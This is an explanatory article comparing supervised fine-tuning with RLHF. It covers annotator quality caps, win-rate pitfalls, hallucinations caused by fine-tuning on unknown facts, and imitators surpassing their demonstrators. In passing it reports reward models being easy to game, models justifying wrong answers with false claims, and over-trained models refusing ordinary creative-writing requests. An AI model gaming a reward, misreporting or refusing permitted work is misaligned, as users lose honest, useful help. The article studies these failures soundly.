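# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback: how they differ in output quality

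## The two training methods and the claim about their quality

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training a language model to answer people's requests. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers. In RLHF, it learns to produce the kind of answer that people prefer when they compare several side by side. Developers usually use both, starting with SFT. Both methods are part of post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after its first long training run on text.

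In that first run, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of words of text. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

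### What people supply

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an annotator reads a prompt and writes a demonstration, which is the reply a good assistant would give. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

In RLHF, annotators compare two or more answers to the same prompt, usually written by the model itself, and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict which one people would prefer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the assistant's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, which limits how far training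 can change the assistant to raise its scores.

OpenAI's InstructGPT made this order of work standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and ran three stages:

| Stage | What people supply | What the developer trains | Training prompts for InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | Written answers | The pretrained model, to imitate them | about 13,000 |
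| Reward model | Rankings of four to nine model answers per prompt | A separate scoring model | 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | No new answers or judgments | The SFT model, to earn higher scores | 31,000 |

SFT trains the model to match one particular text token by token, using demonstrations that don't mark any answer as bad. RLHF, as Lambert points out, works on the whole response and includes negative feedback, which moves the model away from answers judged worse than others.

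Because the third stage starts from the model produced by the first, a study of "SFT versus RLHF" nearly always compares SFT alone with SFT plus RLHF. In *LLAMA 2*, Meta's report on its Llama 2 models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) define RLHF as a procedure for a model that has already been fine-tuned. The second model in such a comparison has therefore had more training and more human data, which may explain some of its advantage. Human comparisons can also influence the SFT baseline. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT model for 16 passes over the data, then chose which version to keep by its score from a reward model trained on such comparisons.

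### One prompt through both methods

One prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper defines serendipity as events turning out happily by chance and asks for a sentence that uses the word. GPT-3, the pretrained model underlying InstructGPT, continued the prompt's pattern instead of writing the sentence. It produced several more definitions, all wrong, each followed by the instruction to use the word in a sentence.

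SFT trains the model to reproduce the labeler's answer. In this example, the answer is a sentence that describes running into Margaret and meeting Tom as "a fortunate stroke of serendipity". Training aims to raise the probability the model assigns to "Running" given the prompt, to "into" given the prompt and "Running", and so on to the full stop. This step gives no credit for an equally good sentence about a lost umbrella, because the labeler did not write it.

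In RLHF, a labeler ranks several answers from the SFT model instead of writing one. Suppose the prompt asks for a sentence using a particular word, and one answer uses the word correctly, another treats it as a synonym for wealth, and a third recites its definition. The labeler's ranking is added to the reward model's training data. Later, in the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes a new answer to a similar prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the algorithm uses the score to make answers of that kind more or less likely.

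After all three stages, InstructGPT restated the definition, which the prompt had not asked for, and then gave an example about Lori, who moves to a city and stumbles on the perfect opening in marketing. The example uses the word correctly but is much longer than the labeler's, which a reader who wanted one sentence would probably prefer. The researchers did not print an answer from the SFT-only model, so this case does not show how much the later stages added.

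### How researchers measure quality

The most common measure in this literature is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's answer to another's. A system's win rate depends on which system it is compared with. In the InstructGPT study, labelers compared each model with the same baseline, the SFT version of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters).

The judge may also be a language model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used one to compare their models' answers with a reference answer on 2,048 test prompts, and two of the researchers labeled 50 comparisons per task as a check. On requests for help, the model judge agreed with the two people 72% and 76% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the two people agreed only 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.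 So a model judge can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, and the results can still be quite noisy.

With a rating scale, people judge each answer by itself. InstructGPT's labelers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and marked whether it had particular faults, such as an invented fact or a failure to follow the instruction. Where a task has a right answer, researchers can measure the share of maths problems a model solves or the share of its programs that pass their tests.

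Most of these numbers are reported as averages, which can hide changes in the worst or best answers. For example, a model whose hundred answers earn ten 1s, eighty 5s and ten 7s on the seven-point scale has a mean of 4.8. Raising the ten 1s to 5s would bring the mean to 5.2, and so would raising twenty of the 5s to 7s, but only the first change would eliminate the terrible answers.

A win rate against a strong opponent can fail to show that a model's worst answers have been removed. Against a rival that always scores 6, the original model wins 10% of the time. The first improved model also wins 10%, because an answer that scores 5 still loses, just as a 1 does. The second improved model wins 30%.

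Meta found the same kind of result in its safety tests. Touvron and colleagues gave roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts to several chat models and had three raters grade each answer from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counting as a safety violation. Falcon, a rival open model, and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat had similar violation rates, 3.88% and 4.45%, but Falcon's mean rating was much lower. Falcon tended to reply in a sentence or two, which left little room for harmful or helpful content, and many of its answers got a 3.

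Different parts of the quality distribution matter for different uses. Someone who samples five answers and keeps one cares about the best of the five, while a company with a public chatbot has to worry about the one reply in a thousand that is bad enough to make the news.

### The claim, and two versions of the cap

The claim to be tested comes from the "Beyond Human Supervision" passage of the Llama 2 paper. Touvron and colleagues write that many on the team preferred supervised annotation at the start of the project because it gives a denser training signal and because reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. By the end, they were convinced that RLHF was more effective, especially for its cost.

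The first half of their argument is about imitation. Even proficient annotators write very differently from one another, and a model that imitates them learns all of this variation, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". In one example from the InstructGPT paper, a prompt asks for one good and one bad trend from a news passage about unemployment. The labeler's demonstration has jobless claims rising from 860,000, but the figure in the passage is 866,000. SFT on that example trains the model towards the wrong figure.

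In RLHF, the reward model soon learns to give bad answers low scores because people are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write one. Over successive rounds of training, "the worst answers are progressively removed". The evidence in the passage is a plot of how the distribution of answers shifts from the SFT model to later versions. The claim is about how often bad answers occur across many answers, so an RLHF model can still give a worse answer in a single case. On the unemployment prompt, InstructGPT's example of a good trend was that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, but the passage says that the pace of gains had slowed.

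In the early RLHF versions of its model, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward-model score, and fine-tuned the model on it much as in SFT. It did not use the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for these versions. Part of the improvement that the passage credits to RLHF therefore came from imitating the answers that scored highest.

Touvron and colleagues write that an SFT model's performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". They argue that RLHF can exceed this limit because the model may find ways of writing that the best annotators would not have found, and people can recognise good work that they could not have produced. They also conjecture ("We posit") that RLHF is the fundamental reason why language models write better than human annotators on some tasks.

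A looser version of the claim puts the ceiling much lower. In November 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that people have an inflated sense of what it means to ask an AI something. In the text that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Karpathy describes the models as trained basically by imitating human labelers, and suggests thinking of the exercise as "asking the average data labeler". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* gives the example of asking for the top ten sights in Amsterdam, where the model's answer resembles what labelers wrote for similar questions. Karpathy was talking about AI assistants in general, not SFT alone, and was trying to make them seem less mysterious. Still, if imitation amounts to averaging, an SFT model's quality is capped near the human average.

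An SFT model that writes better answers than 70% of the people who wrote its demonstrations would refute the average version of the claim but not the Llama 2 version. To refute the Llama 2 version, a model has to beat the best annotators, and a study testing this has to identify them and collect their answers to the same new prompts the model is given.

Even then, "the most skilled annotators" can mean the best individuals overall or whoever is best at a given prompt. A model that wrote verse as well as the team's only poet and code as well as its only programmer would beat every annotator across the whole range of prompts, without exceeding the best of them on any one prompt. A model could also stop producing terrible answers without ever writing anything better than its demonstrators did.

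### Post-training since 2025

People often no longer write the demonstrations, contrary to the assumption in the Llama 2 passage. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an open recipe from Amazon whose SFT stage uses 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation. Several of those datasets contain answers written by other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS.

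Price is one reason to have models produce comparison data. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labeled comparison costs about $1.30, while one in which models write the answers and pick the winner costs one or two cents. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, human effort outside the comparisons themselves now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. The share of the latest models' comparison data that comes from people rather than other models is unknown.

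The reward has also changed. In mathematics and programming, the reward model can be replaced with a check of whether the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. This is called a verifiable reward, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the judge as "a program, not a person, not a learned judge".

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how such rewards became central to post-training. The recipe in 2022 and 2023 was the three-stage one described above. By 2024, open recipes used SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then verifiable rewards. DPO trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. With DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became the main part of the recipe. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist models and merge them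 into one.

RLHF is still used, but in a smaller role. In the Amazon recipe it is the last of eight stages, because Chang and colleagues consider its learned reward the easiest to game and want to expose the model to it as briefly as possible. The stage still raised the model's win rate on a set of creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%.

The source of the demonstrations affects where any cap on imitation would lie. When another model writes them, that model takes the place of the most skilled annotator, and the cap would no longer depend on the skill of the average human labeler.

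## What imitation learns from uneven demonstrations

Some demonstrations will be worse than others, whether people or other models write them. How the bad ones affect an SFT model depends on the loss, the number that training is designed to minimize.

### Matching the whole range of answers

For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $T$ tokens, the SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstration:

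$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to a token. The loss is zero when every token of the demonstration has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. The sum of the logs of the token probabilities is the log-probability of the whole answer, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

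Now imagine that many annotators could answer the same prompt, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of them who would write $y$. The expected loss over their answers splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

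The entropy $H(p)$ measures how much the annotators' answers vary, and training the model can't change it. Training can lower the expected loss only by lowering the other part, the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers call it the forward KL when the average runs over the data, as it does here, and not over the model's own outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the same derivation for pretraining, which uses the same loss on different text.

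Suppose that, for the unemployment prompt from InstructGPT, one labeler in ten would write 860,000 where the passage has 866,000, and the other nine would copy the figure correctly. If the model writes the wrong figure with probability $q$, its expected loss on the figure is $-0.9 \ln(1-q) - 0.1 \ln q$. This loss is lowest at $q = 0.1$, where it equals 0.33. A model that made the mistake only 1% of the time would have a loss of 0.47, so further training on these demonstrations would make it less accurate.

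A model that fits its demonstrators perfectly and samples at temperature 1 (using its probabilities unchanged) writes bad answers as often as they do. The Llama 2 paper makes this point less formally when it notes that an SFT model also learns from its annotators' poor work.

If the quality of the annotators' answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 15.9% of their answers fall below −1 and 2.3% are above +2. The perfect imitator's answers have the same distribution. Collecting ten times as many demonstrations from the same people would not help, because more data only brings the model closer to that distribution. The developer would have to change the distribution, for example by throwing out the weak demonstrations.

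No real model fits its demonstrations this well. A typical dataset has one demonstration per prompt, so the model has to infer the spread of possible answers from similar prompts. Developers also often sample at a lower temperature. The extreme case is greedy decoding, which can cancel out mistakes that vary between annotators.

Still, one early study came fairly close to the prediction. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as demonstrations. Labelers gave top marks to 23% of the posters' summaries and to 20% of those from an SFT model with 6.7 billion parameters. An SFT model with about 13 billion parameters won 43% of its comparisons with the posters' summaries, where an exact imitator would win 50%. These models used greedy decoding, which the researchers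 had found to work better than higher temperatures, so the models would probably have done worse with sampling at temperature 1.

Imitation can thus fall short of the people it imitates, for at least three reasons.

### Serious and trivial errors cost the same

Stiennon and colleagues point out that the SFT objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. One of their Reddit posters, who was about to go on a date, wrote the summary "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified". Suppose a model gives "terrified" a probability of 0.2 and divides the rest among "nervous", "scared" and other words that would be equally good. It also gives "3" a probability of 0.2 and divides the rest among wrong numbers. Each of these adds $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, to the loss. But when the model writes its own summary, choosing a different adjective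 is harmless, while a wrong number makes the summary false four times out of five.

With unlimited data and a large enough model, both errors would disappear. In practice, training reduces some errors while allowing more of others, and much of the reduction in loss may come from matching the demonstrators' wording.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Yoav Goldberg (2023) discusses a related complaint, that SFT penalizes valid answers merely for using different words from the demonstration. He is not convinced by it, because supervised training works very well in practice. That reply seems fair about wording, but it doesn't help with the made-up number, since a model can be good on average while too many of its remaining errors are factual.

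### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

During SFT, the model predicts each token after a passage that a demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues a passage that it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Once the model makes a mistake, the text so far may be unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. The problem is familiar in robotics, where a driving system that has only copied careful drivers has no examples of how to get back into its lane.

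Suppose a model gets one token in 1,000 wrong as long as the text so far looks like its training data. If it always recovers at once, a 500-token answer contains half a wrong token on average. If every token after the first mistake is also wrong, the average rises to about 107 wrong tokens in a 500-token answer and about 368 in a 1,000-token answer. In this worst case, the number of wrong tokens can grow with the square of the length.

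*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed letting the learner act and asking an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the task. RLHF may have some of the same benefit, because the model trains on answers it wrote itself.

Researchers disagree about how close language models come to the worst case. They may stay well short of it, because a paragraph with one wrong word is still mostly ordinary text. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how models continued openings written by people and openings written by the models. Severe exposure bias should have made the continuations of human openings much better, but the effect was limited and did not seem to build up as the text went on. *Why Exposure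 Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors did accumulate and made the text worse, and that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts the next token, did not reflect this.

Both studies looked at free continuation of text, so they are only indirect evidence about assistants. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer evidence from question answering. It found that models would give a wrong answer and then justify it with false statements, which they could often recognize as false when shown them separately. The models included ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had already gone through RLHF, so training on a model's own answers does not reliably fix the problem.

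### Facts the model does not know

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that SFT can teach a model to make things up even when every demonstration is true. The Decoder's account gives the example of a demonstration that gives "Solo" as the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to report what it has learned, but otherwise it teaches the model to answer confidently without having learned the answer. The labeler can't tell which is happening, because they don't know what the model has learned.

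Goldberg spelled out the argument and limited it to requests for knowledge, as opposed to creative writing or questions about a supplied text. A model that doesn't know the fact in a demonstration may memorize it, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may generalize from the demonstration and learn to invent answers. Imitating another model's answers has the same problem, because the two models know different things. The imitator may also learn to say "I don't know" about things it knows.

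Schulman and Goldberg both thought reinforcement learning was the remedy. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that SFT can teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when to do so. Goldberg argues that invented answers are usually wrong, so a model that gets low scores for them will eventually stop inventing them. He writes that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong. It depends on whether the model memorizes or generalizes, and only an experiment can settle that.

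A reader of Goldberg's post objected that SFT models made things up less often than RLHF models in the InstructGPT paper. But that comparison covered tasks such as summarization, where the facts are in the prompt, while Goldberg's argument is about questions that have to be answered without them.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the first careful test. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, factual questions such as where a place is, using ten different prompts and many samples for each question. If the model never gave the right answer, they counted the fact as unknown. If it gave the right answer to every prompt under greedy decoding, they counted the fact as well known. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size and tested it on other questions. They measured accuracy both at the point where it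 peaked on a development set, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, and after 50 passes, when the model had learned every training example:

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well known only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
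| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of the well-known facts wrong. It also did worse on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. But it learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those facts from a mixed training set made almost no difference.

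This is strong evidence that unknown facts can do harm, though not quite the harm Schulman and Goldberg predicted. They worried about questions the model can't answer, but accuracy fell most sharply on questions it could answer before. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model had picked up a habit of guessing or lost old knowledge.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that fine-tuning causes hallucinations mostly through loss of knowledge. They repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model, and accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell about 15 percentage points from its peak. Then they trained the model to say which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. If SFT on unknown facts only taught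 a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should lower accuracy equally. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by 0 to 4 points with the codes. Learning about Bergadena seems to interfere with what the model has stored about similar names, like Milan.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also found that the damage was mostly local. They invented 3,000 people and taught a model about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning. When all the birth years in the fine-tuning data belonged to people the model didn't know, its accuracy on the birth years of people it knew was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% after fine-tuning on known facts only. Accuracy on death years was only about 3 points lower. In a separate test on reasoning questions, the damage spread mainly to questions with similar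 wording, even when they meant something different.

The damage was also much smaller with more ordinary training data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, its accuracy on the facts they tested fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. All their tests used facts the model had known at the start, so the results don't rule out that SFT also teaches it to guess about facts it didn't know.

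For that, a model needs to be able to decline. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, began with 3,468 prompts and answers from a crowd-written dataset, and used another model to split the answers into separate claims. They then questioned the base model, Qwen3-4B, about each factual claim. It could not consistently recall about a fifth of them, so the problem is common in real demonstrations, at least for a small model. From this material they made three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but with different shares of known claims. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

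| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Supported share of all claims made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is close to what Schulman and Goldberg predicted. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose demonstrations stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. By these figures, it made about 2,500 unsupported claims, while the model trained on unknown claims made about 5,700. However, the 50% and 0% models were about equally accurate, so the effect is not steady, and the training answers also differed in how many claims they contained. Some of the improvement must come from skipping obscure people, and the model that refused often gave fewer true facts in total.

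The results don't support the further claim that only reinforcement learning can fix this. In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, while right answers fell only from 43% to 36%. A developer can find out much of what a model knows by testing it before fine-tuning, whereas Goldberg's premise was that nobody knows this.

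Training on comparisons can help too. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of its training. After SFT, the model refused 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After DPO, it refused 200, and 45.7% were supported. When the researchers trained the same base model by SFT alone, on demonstrations with the unknown claims removed, it refused 120, and 47.3% were supported. The training data differed, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods, but it shows that SFT can teach a model to decline more often when it lacks the facts. SFT can also make a model decline too often. The Qwen model trained this way refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, and most of the 30 asked for creative writing.

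## Whether imitation is capped at the human average

A perfect imitator sampling at temperature 1 is, on average, only as good as its demonstrators. This doesn't by itself prove that imitation is capped at the human average, because a lower temperature can change the result and demonstrators don't all answer the same prompts. A model can also be compared with more than one human standard.

### Four human benchmarks

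Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, defines four benchmarks by the error that a model has to match. Suppose three people measure two tables. On the first table, Ana is exactly right, Ben is 3 cm too high and Caro is 6 cm too low. On the second, Ana is 6 cm too high, Ben is 3 cm too low and Caro is exactly right. Writing $a$ for the true answer, $\hat a_i$ for person $i$'s answer and $m$ for the number of people, and tidying Cunningham's notation a little, the benchmarks are:

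| Benchmark | Squared error to match | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average person | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 15 |
| The averaged answer | $\mathbb{E}[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ | 1 |
| The best single person | $\min_i \mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 9 (Ben) |
| The best person on each question | $\mathbb{E}[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 0 (Ana, then Caro) |

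Averaging works well here because the errors point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all three people had used a tape measure that added 5 cm to every reading, the averaged answer would have an error of 26, while Caro's answer alone would have an error of 13. Cunningham therefore doesn't rank the averaged answer against the best single person, because either can be harder to beat.

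Cunningham then derives five routes by which an imitator could pass these benchmarks:

| Route | Source of the advantage | Hardest benchmark it can beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less noise | The model gives the typical answer, without individual slips | The best single person |
| Specialization | People write mostly about what they know, so the typical answer comes from a specialist | The best single person |
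| Interpolation | The model combines things that different people know | The best person on each question |
| Different priors | The model finds a pattern in the data that people missed | The best person on each question |
| Tacit knowledge | The model learns how people judge things, and a search finds what they would judge best | The best person on each question |

If a model outperforms the people it imitates only by making fewer random errors or by drawing on different people's specialties, someone must still have given a good answer for it to copy, so it can hardly beat the best person on each question. Numerical estimates are a partial exception, because the average of a high guess and a low one can be closer to the truth than either.

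### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

For a question with one right answer, the equivalent of the human average is the most common answer. A model that has learned how often people give each answer will give the most common one under greedy decoding.

Imagine a quiz in which every question has two possible answers. On 70% of the questions, 70% of the demonstrators are right. On the other 30%, a shared misconception (that Sydney is the capital of Australia, say) leaves only 20% of them right. The average demonstrator scores 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%. A perfect imitator's score depends on how it picks its answers:

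| How the imitator answers | Ordinary questions | Questions with a misconception | Whole quiz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 70% | 20% | 55% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 84% | 6% | 61% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Greedy decoding scores 15 points higher than the average person, without any information about which answers are right. But it answers every question about a common misconception incorrectly, while sampling would answer those questions correctly a fifth of the time.

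Whether the model's 70% also beats the best single person depends on who the well-informed 20% are. If a different fifth of the group avoids each misconception, everyone scores close to 55% and the model beats them all. If the same fifth avoids every misconception, those demonstrators score 79% and beat the model.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this reasoning into theorems. They use "transcendence" for an imitator that earns a higher average reward than the best single person it imitates. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of answers from demonstrator $i$, and $R(f_i)$ its average reward. If all $k$ demonstrators are equally likely to answer any prompt, a perfect imitator learns the plain average of their distributions, and its reward at temperature 1 is

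$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

This is the average version of the cap, and it is true under these conditions. The conditions no longer hold when the temperature is lowered. Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator beats the best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving the most probable answer would also beat that demonstrator. An imitator can do this even with a single demonstrator. If the demonstrator knows every answer but picks at random one time in ten, the imitator makes mistakes as often as the demonstrator when sampled at temperature 1, but makes none under greedy decoding.

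### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings give a clear measure of skill. They used about a billion human games from the website Lichess to train small language models (50 million parameters) that predict the next character of a game record. The training data included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500.

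Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. That put the first model about 500 points above its best training players, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 95%. These two models passed their players' maximum rating only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't pass 1500 at all.

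Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, only from 37.8% to 40.0%. But in some positions the chance rose by more than 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak players making reasonable moves for a while and then blundering at a key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, any one blunder is rarely the most common move.

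Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1000-rated player does resemble a 1500-rated player who makes them. They measured how much people's moves varied in common positions and found less variety as the rating limit rose. This is consistent with their explanation, but diversity and strength changed together across just three datasets, so something else about stronger players could be responsible. In a simulation where the researchers controlled how much five artificial experts differed, the imitator outperformed the best expert when diversity was high and the temperature was low.

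The chess result refutes any general claim that an imitator can't beat the best person it learned from. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the result is about removing errors. They found no evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert couldn't. The ratings also come from games against an engine, not against the people whose games the models copied.

A follow-up closer to SFT, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts about invented people and places, so the model couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining. In one experiment, each expert had only 20% of the facts right and a random error for each of the others. After training on text from 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'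 level.

Experts who are wrong 80% of the time can still be useful teachers if their wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, because the right answer is then the most common one even though only a fifth of them give it. Real people are more likely to share the same mistakes, so their most common answer can be wrong.

### When the people who know write the most

Specialization can help even when the errors don't cancel. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. An imitator trained on their answers and sampled at temperature 1 would also score 60% if each wrote half the answers in both fields. If each wrote 80% of the answers in their own field, the imitator would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% at the same temperature, higher than either of them.

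Zhang and colleagues' theorem rules this out only because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer everything. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they prove that an imitator sampling at temperature 1 can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the quality of $a$'s answers to question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the training answers to $x$ that $a$ wrote. In words, whoever is better at a question must tend to be the one who answers it. If the lawyer and the doctor each wrote only 20% of the answers in their own field, the imitator would score 42%, well below either of them.

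Greedy decoding can sometimes find the specialist's answer without this help. Suppose there are ten specialists, each in a different field, and every question has four possible answers. Each specialist is always right in their own field and guesses at random elsewhere, so each scores 32.5% overall. On any question, the right answer also has a probability of 32.5% in the combined data, but each wrong answer has only 22.5%, so greedy decoding scores 100%. This fails if the nine non-specialists share a misconception, because their wrong answer is then more common in the data than the specialist's right one. Greedy decoding would then choose the right answer only if the specialist had written more than nine times as many answers on the subject as each of the others.

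In Abreu and colleagues' experiment on specialization, each simulated expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. With enough experts, the model got close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more the experts kept to what they knew. The researchers filled the gaps in each expert's knowledge with random errors, so some of the accuracy probably came from those errors canceling out rather than from specialization.

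People on the open web tend to write about what they know. Cunningham points out that a language model will therefore answer questions about water like a hydrologist and about bugs like an entomologist, but also about astrology like an astrologer. On topics where the people who write the most know the least, such as conspiracy theories, a model that imitates them could do worse than the average person.

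Paid annotators don't choose their subjects in the same way, so someone with no legal training may have to answer a legal question because it is next in the queue. Cunningham suggests that fine-tuning on such answers may make a model less able to use niche knowledge, while improving most benchmark scores. A developer could avoid some of this by sending legal prompts to lawyers.

### Answers that no demonstrator could give

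A menu can illustrate Cunningham's argument for interpolation. Ana knows that a burger with cheese and bacon costs $12, and that one with only bacon costs $10. Ben also knows the $12 price, and he knows that a burger with only cheese costs $9. Neither knows the price of a plain burger. Someone who knows all three prices can work out that cheese adds $2 and bacon adds $3, so a plain burger should cost $7. A model that learns to predict what both Ana and Ben write could correctly answer a question that neither of them could.

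Real examples are harder to find. In 2023 Cunningham couldn't name a clear question that a language model could answer and no person could. The nearest case was GPT-3, which answered questions fairly well in Catalan even though only about 0.02% of its training text was in that language. It probably answered some questions that no Catalan speaker could, but this falls short of a clear example because speakers of other languages knew the answers.

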